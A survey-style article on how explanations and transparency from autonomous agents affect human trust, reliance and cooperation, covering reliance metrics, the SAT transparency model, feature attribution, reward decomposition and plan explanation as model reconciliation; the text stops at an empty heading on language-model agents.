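# Explainability of autonomous agents and its effect on human reliance and cooperation

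## What do trust, reliance and cooperation mean when the partner is a machine?

An autonomous agent is a machine that chooses or recommends actions towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include autopilots, assembly-line robots, systems that recommend drug doses, and programs that carry out office tasks on a computer. An agent is explainable to the extent that people can understand why it does what it does. Much of the interest in explainability comes from the hope that people who can see what an agent is doing, and why, will rely on it when they should and overrule it when they should not.

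Suppose a hospital doctor has to decide how much insulin to give a patient. The doctor has five units in mind, but a dosing system recommends eight. The system's reliability is the share of its recommendations that are right, say nine in ten. The doctor trusts the system to some degree, which a researcher could ask about in a questionnaire. If the doctor then gives the eight units, that act is reliance. The dose the patient gets, right or wrong, is the joint result of the doctor and the system.

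A tired doctor may distrust a dosing system and follow it anyway, so raising trust may not change reliance. A change in reliance may not help the patient either, because a doctor with complete faith in the system will give the wrong dose when it is wrong, and a suspicious one may reject a correct dose.

### Agents, transparency and explanation

What it means to rely on an agent depends on the agent's role. The insulin dosing system only advises, and the doctor can stop and think before accepting or rejecting its recommendation. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) contrast this kind of decision with real-time work, where person and agent act continuously and neither can wait for full information.

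Other agents act by themselves while a person supervises. *How Can I Trust You?* describes conditional driving automation, in which the car steers, controls its speed and monitors the road. A driver relies on it by leaving it switched on and watching the road less, and there may be no single moment of acceptance.

An agent can also work as a teammate, with person and machine each adjusting to what the other does. *Humans vs. Robots* (Merwin, Hammack and colleagues, 2026) describes robots moving into this role, in which people expect them to coordinate and signal relevant information. Often a gesture or movement is the only signal the person gets.

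Transparency is how far a person can see what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Explanation is a narrower term for information given to a person about why the agent chose or recommended an action. A map of a drone's planned route makes the drone more transparent but doesn't explain why it chose that route. A line of text linking the eight units to the patient's last three blood-sugar readings is an explanation, even if it is a poor one. Neither transparency nor explanation guarantees understanding. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, distinguishes how visible a system's workings are from how understandable its reasoning seems to the user, and warns that users may overestimate how much they understand.

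### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Many later researchers have adopted this definition. The paper places trust in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, trust does not always lead to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

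Trust can rest on information about an agent's performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the agent does, including its record. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For the doctor, a chart of last year's dosing errors concerns performance, the readings behind today's eight units concern process, and a note that the developers built the system for adults concerns purpose. If the patient is a child, that note matters more than the chart. Explanations of single decisions mostly provide information about process, so they can make a system seem more trustworthy without showing how often it fails.

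Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot really trust it, because trust requires a partner capable of good will or of answering to a commitment, and a machine is capable of neither. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) discuss this objection in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. They reply that people may treat machines as things to be trusted even if the philosophers are right, and that this is a question for psychology. Lee and See had already conceded part of the objection, writing that automation has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers. Research on reliance can leave the dispute open, because what matters there is whether the attitude predicts what people do, whatever it is called.

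Lee and See advised engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the agent can do. Trust that exceeds the agent's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. They also asked how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A person may judge a system about right overall but fail to notice that one of its modes is poor, or that it does badly in fog.

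Checking calibration therefore requires measuring both the person's trust and the machine's performance. In Rehman's survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, respondents who felt that their trust matched their chosen system's performance also reported relying on it more. But Rehman had no data on how well those systems performed, and acknowledges that the survey cannot show whether anyone's trust was in fact well calibrated.

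Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts the agent's correct output and rejects its wrong output. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. Older papers call these failures misuse and disuse, terms that go back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They defined misuse as overreliance that can lead to lapses in monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect of automation that could have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

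Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in one of every thousand checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of healthy checks. It will still produce about ten false alarms for every real one, so an operator may understandably start to ignore it.

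Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without seeking or weighing contrary evidence, can lead to overreliance. A doctor who gives the eight units a system recommends without opening the patient's chart shows this bias even if eight is the correct dose. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

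### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

The usual safeguard against a machine's errors is to have a person watch it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial process plants and aircraft to explain why this works badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong.

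Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over manual control is also difficult because skill decays without practice. An expert who has spent months watching may have become a beginner again, and will be called on when the plant is behaving strangely. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to react to a sudden failure has no such time. A good automatic controller also compensates for a developing fault, which hides the fault until it is beyond control.

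Supervising a computer is also difficult in principle, because the owners installed it to decide better or faster than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is deciding well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She argued that if people must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria that they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its steps back to the point where they first disagreed.

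This early argument for transparency is more demanding than many later ones because it requires engineers to constrain how the agent decides, rather than add a display afterwards. Bainbridge was also sceptical about displays, arguing that operators will not watch a screen for a fault that almost never occurs. Transparency can help someone who is already monitoring the agent, but it is much less clear that it prompts anyone to start. Lee and See report one remedy that acts directly on attention. In a simulated flight task, having the person monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes substantially improved their later detection of automation failures.

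### When trust and reliance part

If trust closely determined reliance, researchers could use questionnaires about trust instead of observing behaviour. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested the link by changing an aid's reliability while people were using it. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, when the split was 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten images, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed that they could trust the system.

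The researchers measured what they called dependence, which was how often participants switched their answer when the aid disagreed with their first one. They avoided the word "reliance" because some specialists use it only for accepting a system's silence and use "compliance" for acting on its alarms, as Patton (2023) explains in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. In the broader sense of accepting an agent's advice or leaving it in control, reliance covers both. Dependence rose in the group whose aid became more reliable and fell in the group whose aid became less reliable. Reported trust did not differ between the groups and did not change reliably over the blocks.

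The evidence for this finding is real but limited. The two groups' trends differed clearly, but neither was statistically significant on its own. The researchers recruited 139 people and analysed 80, excluding those whose unaided answers were close to guessing. They detected no change in trust, but they measured it with a single slider and could have missed one.

Final accuracy followed the aid's reliability much more strongly, but that is weak evidence about reliance. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, and who switches to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements however good the aid is, would reach 82% accuracy with a perfect aid and 62% with a coin-flipping one. Accuracy would differ by 20 points with no change in the person's behaviour. Earlier work on the same question had used performance as a proxy for dependence, and Holland and colleagues were right to measure switching directly.

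Other evidence also suggests that trust and dependence are only loosely connected. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations between the two across people and found them quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence as reliability increased. In Holland's experiment, however, it was dependence that changed, so neither is always the more sensitive. Merwin and colleagues describe a simulated evacuation in which people overwhelmingly followed a robot's directions, even though they could report that it had been a bad guide earlier.

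Daronnat and colleagues found a closer link between trust and reliance. Thirty people played a missile-defence game with several aiming agents, and the researchers could reliably estimate each player's reported trust from performance, difficulty and reliance on the agent. The study's design may explain part of the disagreement. Each player used several agents, and the difference between them was easy to notice, since the good ones hit about 70% of targets and the poor ones 30%. A person may rely more on the agents they trust more, even if people who are generally trusting rely on agents no more than sceptical people do.

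Trust in an agent and reliance on it can differ for reasons that have little to do with the agent. *Transparent systems, opaque results* points out that a hard task can lead people to rely on an aid even when they would do better alone. The aid's errors on hard tasks can then lead them to rely on it less. Self-confidence and workload also affect reliance. An experiment that reports only trust ratings therefore has not measured reliance.

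### Coordination and cooperation

So far, the person and the agent have had the same goal. The doctor and the dosing system both work toward the right dose, and a firefighter and a search robot both work to find the survivor. Coordination means fitting actions together in pursuit of a shared goal. It typically fails because of misunderstandings, and information about the other party's plan should help to repair them.

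Cooperation, in the stricter sense, arises between parties whose interests partly conflict. For example, an automated car and a human driver may want the same gap in traffic, or a buyer may negotiate with a software agent that works for the seller. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Seeing the partner's plan clearly does not necessarily help here, because it might reassure a player that cooperation is safe or show exactly when the player would benefit from exploiting the partner.

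Lee and See's account of trust fits this situation less well, because it starts from an agent that helps a person reach their own goals. They saw a further obstacle in the missing symmetry between people and machines, since two people each know that the other is forming a view of them and behave accordingly. In one experiment they describe, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller was used in both conditions. Participants who thought that others would see them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but not to the machine.

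A machine partner also changes how trust and cooperation can be measured. Economists study trust between people with a game in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system in the second role is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is unclear what the amount sent to it measures. Researchers also cannot simply apply measures of appropriate reliance to cooperation, because a decision to cooperate is not correct or incorrect in the way that a drug dose is.

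### The hypothesis

For advice and supervision, the claim under test is that transparency lets people fit their reliance to each case, which requires more than good calibration on average. A doctor who knows that the dosing system in the earlier example is right nine times in ten might accept 90 of every 100 recommendations, choosing them without regard to their content. The doctor's trust would match the system's reliability, but on average the doctor would still accept nine of the ten wrong doses and reject nine of the 90 right ones.

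This doctor has no way to tell which recommendations are wrong, and an explanation is supposed to provide one. Studies of trust alone cannot show whether it does. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That correlation would be just as likely if explanations made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice. To show whether explanations help people recognize bad advice or just make them more accepting, an experiment has to include cases where the agent is wrong and record how people respond.

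## How can we tell whether people rely on an agent appropriately?

An experiment that includes wrong recommendations still needs a way to score people's responses. Many researchers use agreement with the agent, trust ratings, or the accuracy of final decisions, which are all easy to collect. Any of these measures can rise while people get worse at rejecting wrong advice.

### Agreement, trust and accuracy

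Agreement, the share of a person's final decisions that match the agent's, can be high even if the person never looks at the agent's answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, a person working alone is right 80% of the time, an agent is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Their answers will match in 65% of cases, because both will be right in 60% and both wrong in 5%.

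Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how often people switch to the agent's answer, as Holland and colleagues did, but that rate includes switches to wrong answers. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

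Trust ratings, as already noted, track behaviour only loosely, and so do people's ratings of their own reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-rated reliance explained only 18% of the variation in how often people followed an AI system's advice. Clinicians' self-reports have also failed to match their behaviour. Even if self-ratings correlated perfectly with how often people accept advice, the questionnaire would only be a substitute for the acceptance rate and would have the same faults.

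Accuracy seems safer, since good decisions are the point of having the agent. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why it can still mislead. Suppose people accept a share A of recommendations without regard to their content, like the doctor who accepted 90 of every 100. If there are two possible answers and the agent is right with probability p, their expected accuracy is

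A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

When an agent is right more than half the time on a two-option task, people's accuracy rises as they accept more of its recommendations, even if they haven't learned which ones to accept. For example, if the agent is right 70% of the time, accepting a random 90% of its recommendations instead of a random 50% raises accuracy from 50% to 66%.

Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this agent but change reliance in opposite directions. With the first, acceptance falls from 50% to 30%, and people reject every wrong recommendation. With the second, acceptance rises to 90%, and people accept every wrong recommendation and reject only correct ones.

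### Separating skill from willingness

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance by scoring people's responses to right and wrong recommendations separately. The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that a person accepts. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share that the person rejects. For an agent that acts by itself, a hit means leaving it in control while it is working properly, and a false acceptance means leaving it in control while it is failing.

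Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines these rates into two quantities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory supposes that each recommendation gives the person some impression of how sound it is, and that the person accepts it if the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong recommendations make, in units of their spread. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, become

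d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting whatever the agent recommends, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting it.

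A hypothetical agent is right in 75 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. One group sees only its recommendations, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 75) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 25) | 10 | 16 |
| Agreement with the agent | 70% | 88% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 75% | 81% |
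| Hit rate | 80% | 96% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 36% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Response bias, c | −0.29 | −1.05 |

The group that saw the explanations was much more inclined to accept the agent's advice and caught only 9 of the 25 errors, while the other group caught 15. The explanations nevertheless look successful when judged by agreement, accuracy and even sensitivity.

The explanations reduce total harm only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. Suppose it does ten times as much, and count each rejection of a right recommendation as one unit of harm. The group without explanations then incurs 10 × 10 + 15 = 115 units, and the group with them incurs 16 × 10 + 3 = 163. Both groups would have done better to reject every recommendation, which would have resulted in 75 units.

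*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how often the agent is right, how well the person can tell cases apart, and the relative costs of the two errors. With a d′ of 1.39 and these costs, the best c is about +0.86, which would lower the total cost to about 57. With a d′ of 1.10, the lowest achievable cost is about 66. So the explanations may have given people useful information, but they lost the benefit by accepting too readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines overreliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes".

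However, a neutral c is not always the goal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Participants would have done better by accepting more of the AI's advice.

The rise in d′ also needs careful interpretation. In the invented example, the gap between the hit rate and the false acceptance rate shrank from 40 percentage points to 32. d′ rose anyway because the formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, which makes the hit rate's rise from 80% to 96% a bigger step than the false acceptance rate's rise from 40% to 64%. If that assumption is wrong, the explanations may not have helped people tell good advice from bad. Papers that report d′ should therefore report both rates as well.

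### Did the advice change the answer?

Scores computed over all cases can also be high when a person did not rely on the agent. A person who is right 80% of the time and ignores the agent will appear to accept 80% of its right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones. That gives a d′ of 1.68, higher than either group in the table. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice. They need to know what the person would have done alone.

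For numerical decisions, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

(final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a doctor first plans to give five units of insulin, sees a recommendation of eight and settles on six and a half, the weight is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer. It also doesn't account for the correct dose, so a weight of 0.5 could be ideal or dangerous.

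*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures for decisions with right and wrong answers. Both leave out cases where the person and the agent already agree. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of cases in which people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage in which people kept their answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

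They tested the measures on 200 people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each participant classified 16 reviews, answering once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. For half the participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in reliance.

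In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants without highlighting switched in 29.6% of the cases where they should have and 28.1% of the cases where they should not have. They were mostly reluctant to change their minds and could hardly tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues instead read this group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. They also argue that highlighting did more than make people readier to switch, because self-reliance did not fall significantly. But the margin of error includes a fall of nine or ten points, as large as the gain in AI reliance, so highlighting may only have made people readier to switch.

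The same reluctance appears across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, in which Berger and colleagues found that people adopted opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. Four of the datasets included explanations, which produced no clear overall pattern in either measure.

Merging the two rates into a single score would again hide whether people had become better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

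Another objection is that judging each acceptance by its outcome is unfair, because accepting advice that is 90% likely to be right is sensible even when it turns out wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the agent when the two disagree. They then separate the person's shortfall into the part that comes from following the agent too often or too rarely and the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases.

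Take 100 disagreements in which the agent is right 60 times and the person 40 times. The baseline, R₀, is the score from always backing the better party, here 60. Suppose that an ideal judge could pick the right side every time, so that the benchmark, R, is 100. The person follows the agent 70 times, 50 of them rightly, and ends with a score, B, of 70. An ideal judge who also had to follow the agent 70 times would score 90, which is called Rₘ. The two losses are then:

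- reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = 10/40, or 25%
- discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = 20/40, or 50%

In this example, correcting how often the person follows the agent could recover at most 25% of the possible gain, while following it equally often but in the right cases would recover 50%.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal's team suspected overreliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this barely lowered their performance. Nearly all of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. A weakness of the main analysis is that its benchmark uses hindsight, so it counts unforeseeable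 errors as failures to discriminate between good and bad advice. Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative benchmark led to the same conclusions. If they are right, telling users to be more sceptical would have helped little in that experiment.

### What an experiment needs

To calculate any of these measures, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong. They can select cases with established answers or plant errors themselves. They also need a group that receives the same advice without explanations, so they can separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

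Measuring how well people do without the agent is also important. In Schemmer's group without highlighting, accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it, which comparing only the two assisted groups would not have revealed. The baseline also shows whether people's judgments could improve on the agent's. Guo and colleagues found that in the original hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal judge would have gained little by consulting them.

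An easy way to get this baseline is to ask each person for an answer before they see the agent's advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. However, Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to an answer once they have given it, and that in many workplaces people get the advice before they have formed a view. Using a separate group that works without the agent avoids both problems, but researchers then can't tell who changed their mind.

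Having enough errors to count is the easiest requirement for an experiment to miss. If each group in the invented example had made 100 independent decisions, the standard error of the difference in d′ would be about 0.48, larger than the difference of 0.30. Each group would need about 1,000 decisions, 250 of them with wrong advice, for that difference to reach two standard errors. Scores for individuals are even less reliable. Someone who sees four wrong recommendations and rejects them all has a false acceptance rate of zero, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases, giving a rate of 0.5/5, or 10%.

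Researchers often show participants a larger share of errors than the agent would normally make. Schemmer's AI was 86% accurate, but half of the advice that participants saw was wrong. The extra errors make reliance rates easier to estimate but harder to apply elsewhere, because people tend to depend less on an aid that errs more. Differences in stakes also make the rates harder to apply. Schemmer's participants earned 12 cents for every correct decision, so they lost as much by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. A doctor choosing an insulin dose might well set a different threshold for accepting advice.

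These methods are even harder to apply to agents built on language models, because a long answer can be partly right, and a user may adopt some of it, edit some and ignore the rest over several exchanges. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest scoring the parts of an answer separately, planting errors in some of them, and recording whether users check the sources before accepting the answer.

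## What can an agent show about itself, and how are explanations produced?

In experiments on reliance, an "explanation" can be anything from a symbol on a map to several paragraphs from a language model. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what information about the agent people saw and whether it was true.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the SAT model, a widely used scheme for sorting what a display contains. Psychologists use "situation awareness" to mean keeping track of a changing environment. Mica Endsley describes it as noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model lists what an interface has to supply about an agent to support each of these.

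Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs behind the plan. Level 3 covers what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes two experiments in which people directed uncrewed vehicles, and the screens below come from those experiments. The level 1 line is from one experiment and the rest are from the other, where the Hawk is an aerial drone and the Panther travels by road.

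| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1: goals and actions | "A1 sector search on friendly boat" |
| 2: reasoning | "Hawk is the fastest UAV. Panther has pedestrian avoidance technology." |
| 3: projected outcome | The Hawk should arrive first, and the Panther should make good speed on the base road. |
| 3: uncertainty | "It is uncertain how long the search will take." The plan assumes a quick find. |

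Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may not need all three levels, only the proposed action and its likely outcome. However, experimenters usually add each level to the ones before it, so people who see more kinds of information also have more to read. The levels also leave a lot of room for interpretation. In one experiment that Bhaskara reviewed, the most transparent screen added only the age of the report behind a recommendation, such as one hour, and operators seemed unsure what it meant.

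A display can also convey much of this without sentences. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Its screen shows the robot's location and resources at level 1, the main motive for its current action (such as saving time) at level 2, and its expected use of resources at level 3. Hazy areas around the map symbols represent uncertainty. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or graphics over bare probabilities, because a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight even though the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1, but they acknowledge that the evidence on how best to show uncertainty is unclear.

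Chen and colleagues expected a transparent display to lower trust in an unreliable agent. But this effect depends on the display being accurate, and the SAT model doesn't cover where the information comes from. A designer could write the line about the Panther's pedestrian avoidance by hand, even if that feature had no effect on the plan.

### Explaining a single output

Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs that led to it. Suppose the insulin system from earlier would recommend four units for a patient with average blood sugar and average weight. Entering the real patient's blood sugar alone raises the figure to six, entering the weight alone raises it to five, and entering both produces the eight units that the doctor sees. The two inputs together add four units, but blood sugar adds two if it is entered first and three if it is entered second. A common solution is the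 Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each input's contribution over the possible orders, which gives blood sugar 2.5 units and weight 1.5.

Those figures would change if the comparison were with a patient other than the average one. They also show only how much each input mattered to the system, not how much it should have. For images, similar calculations produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the output.

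Another approach is to show the doctor similar past cases. A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers before producing an output, and software can find the earlier patients whose lists are closest to the current patient's. The doctor can see what doses those patients needed, but their cases may not have influenced the recommendation. To find the training cases that did, engineers have to estimate how the output would change if they left each case out of the training data, which takes much more computation.

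A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the last reading had been 9 instead of 14, the system would have recommended five units. Software finds a counterfactual by altering the inputs, running the system again, and keeping the smallest alteration that changes the output. Many alterations usually do, but some are useless to the doctor, such as making the patient 20 years younger, so the designer has to decide which kinds of change to allow.

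### Explaining a choice between actions

Explanations of agents that act over time need to cover the later consequences of their actions. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards. It learns a Q-value for each action in each situation, which is the total future reward expected from taking that action and then following its usual policy, with later rewards normally counting for somewhat less. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q-value.

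Comparing two Q-values shows how strongly the agent favours one action, but not why. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, get at the reasons by splitting the reward into meaningful types before training and learning a separate Q-value for each. The overall Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where s is the situation, a is the action and c runs over the types of reward. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two corridors:

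| | Time | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| Corridor B | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| A minus B | −2 | +5 | +3 |

The robot prefers corridor A by 3 points because A scores 2 points lower on time but 5 points higher on safety. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. It works well as a bar chart. In *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested such charts on people with no expertise in the field.

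With ten or more types of reward, the full chart may overwhelm people, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also compute a shorter version. They add up the chosen action's disadvantages, here 2 points, and then select its advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. If corridor A also had a 1-point advantage on battery wear, the shorter version would omit it, because the 5 points for safety already outweigh the 2 lost on time.

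The bars can still mislead if the agent learns its Q-values incorrectly. An earlier method, HRA, learns each component as though the agent would then pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an HRA agent in a small grid world containing cliffs, gold and treasure. When it reached the square directly below the treasure, it pushed against a wall until time ran out. The cause was visible in the separate Q-values. Taking the treasure would end the game, and the Q-values for gold were learned as though the agent would fetch some gold first if the game continued, which it never did.

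People might want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the agent's choice, and also to predict rewards accurately. In this case the bars were faithful, because the inflated value for gold really did make the agent push against the wall, but they predicted the rewards wrongly. In the terms of the SAT model, they gave good level 2 information and bad level 3 information.

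Juozapaitis and colleagues corrected the forecasts by changing how the agent learns. Their method finds the next action with the highest total Q-value, then updates every component on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They proved that the components converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof does not cover agents that estimate Q-values with neural networks, although in the grid world the estimates came close to the true values. Reward decomposition also requires designers to choose the reward types before training (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), so they can't simply add it to an agent that someone else has built.

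People who supervise an agent for months may care more about its general habits than about any one choice. A policy summary shows these habits in a few short clips. Software runs the agent through many simulated trips and scores the importance of each moment by the gap between the Q-values of the agent's best and worst actions. The gap is small in an empty corridor and large at the top of a staircase, where a wrong turn would be disastrous. The software then shows the highest-scoring moments, leaving out near-duplicates. Because the scores come from the agent's own Q-values, the summary may leave out staircases if the agent hasn't learned that they are dangerous, even though a supervisor would most need to see those clips.

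### Explaining a plan to someone who sees the task differently

All these methods describe the agent's own calculations. A person may understand those calculations perfectly and still find the behaviour odd because they have a different model of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a change to the person's model. In their account, a plan needs explaining when it is optimal in the agent's model but not in the person's, and the ideal explanation is the smallest change to the person's model that makes the plan optimal there too.

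One example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Asked to carry a block elsewhere, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to someone who thinks the robot can drive off without doing so. The smallest sufficient explanation is that the robot can only move with its arm tucked.

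To find that explanation, the software starts from the person's model and tries correcting one fact at a time, such as what an action requires, does or costs. After each correction, it finds the best plan in the revised model, and it tries larger sets of corrections until the robot's plan is the best. Listing every difference between the two models would be easier to compute, but the list could be far too long to take in.

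A minimal explanation can also become invalid when the person learns more. The Fetch has to crouch to move, and tucking its arm also makes it crouch. Someone who was told only about the arm and later learns that the robot must crouch to move will think the plan is missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction to the person's model can invalidate it, but monotonic explanations need more detail. There may also be several minimal explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

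The method assumes that the robot has an accurate model of what the person believes, and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Its most serious limitation for reliance is that every correction moves the person's beliefs towards the robot's model. If that model wrongly shows a corridor as open, a successful explanation will persuade the person that it is open. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the person might correct the robot instead, but their algorithm doesn't support this.

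Alternatively, the person can ask "why not corridor B?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns such a question into a constraint on the agent's planning model. The planner then produces the best plan that uses corridor B, and the person can compare it with the original plan. An agent can also avoid the need for some explanations by choosing a plan that people expect, even if it is less efficient. Legible movement, which lets an observer infer a robot's goal early, is based on a similar idea.

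### How language-model agents produce plans and reasons

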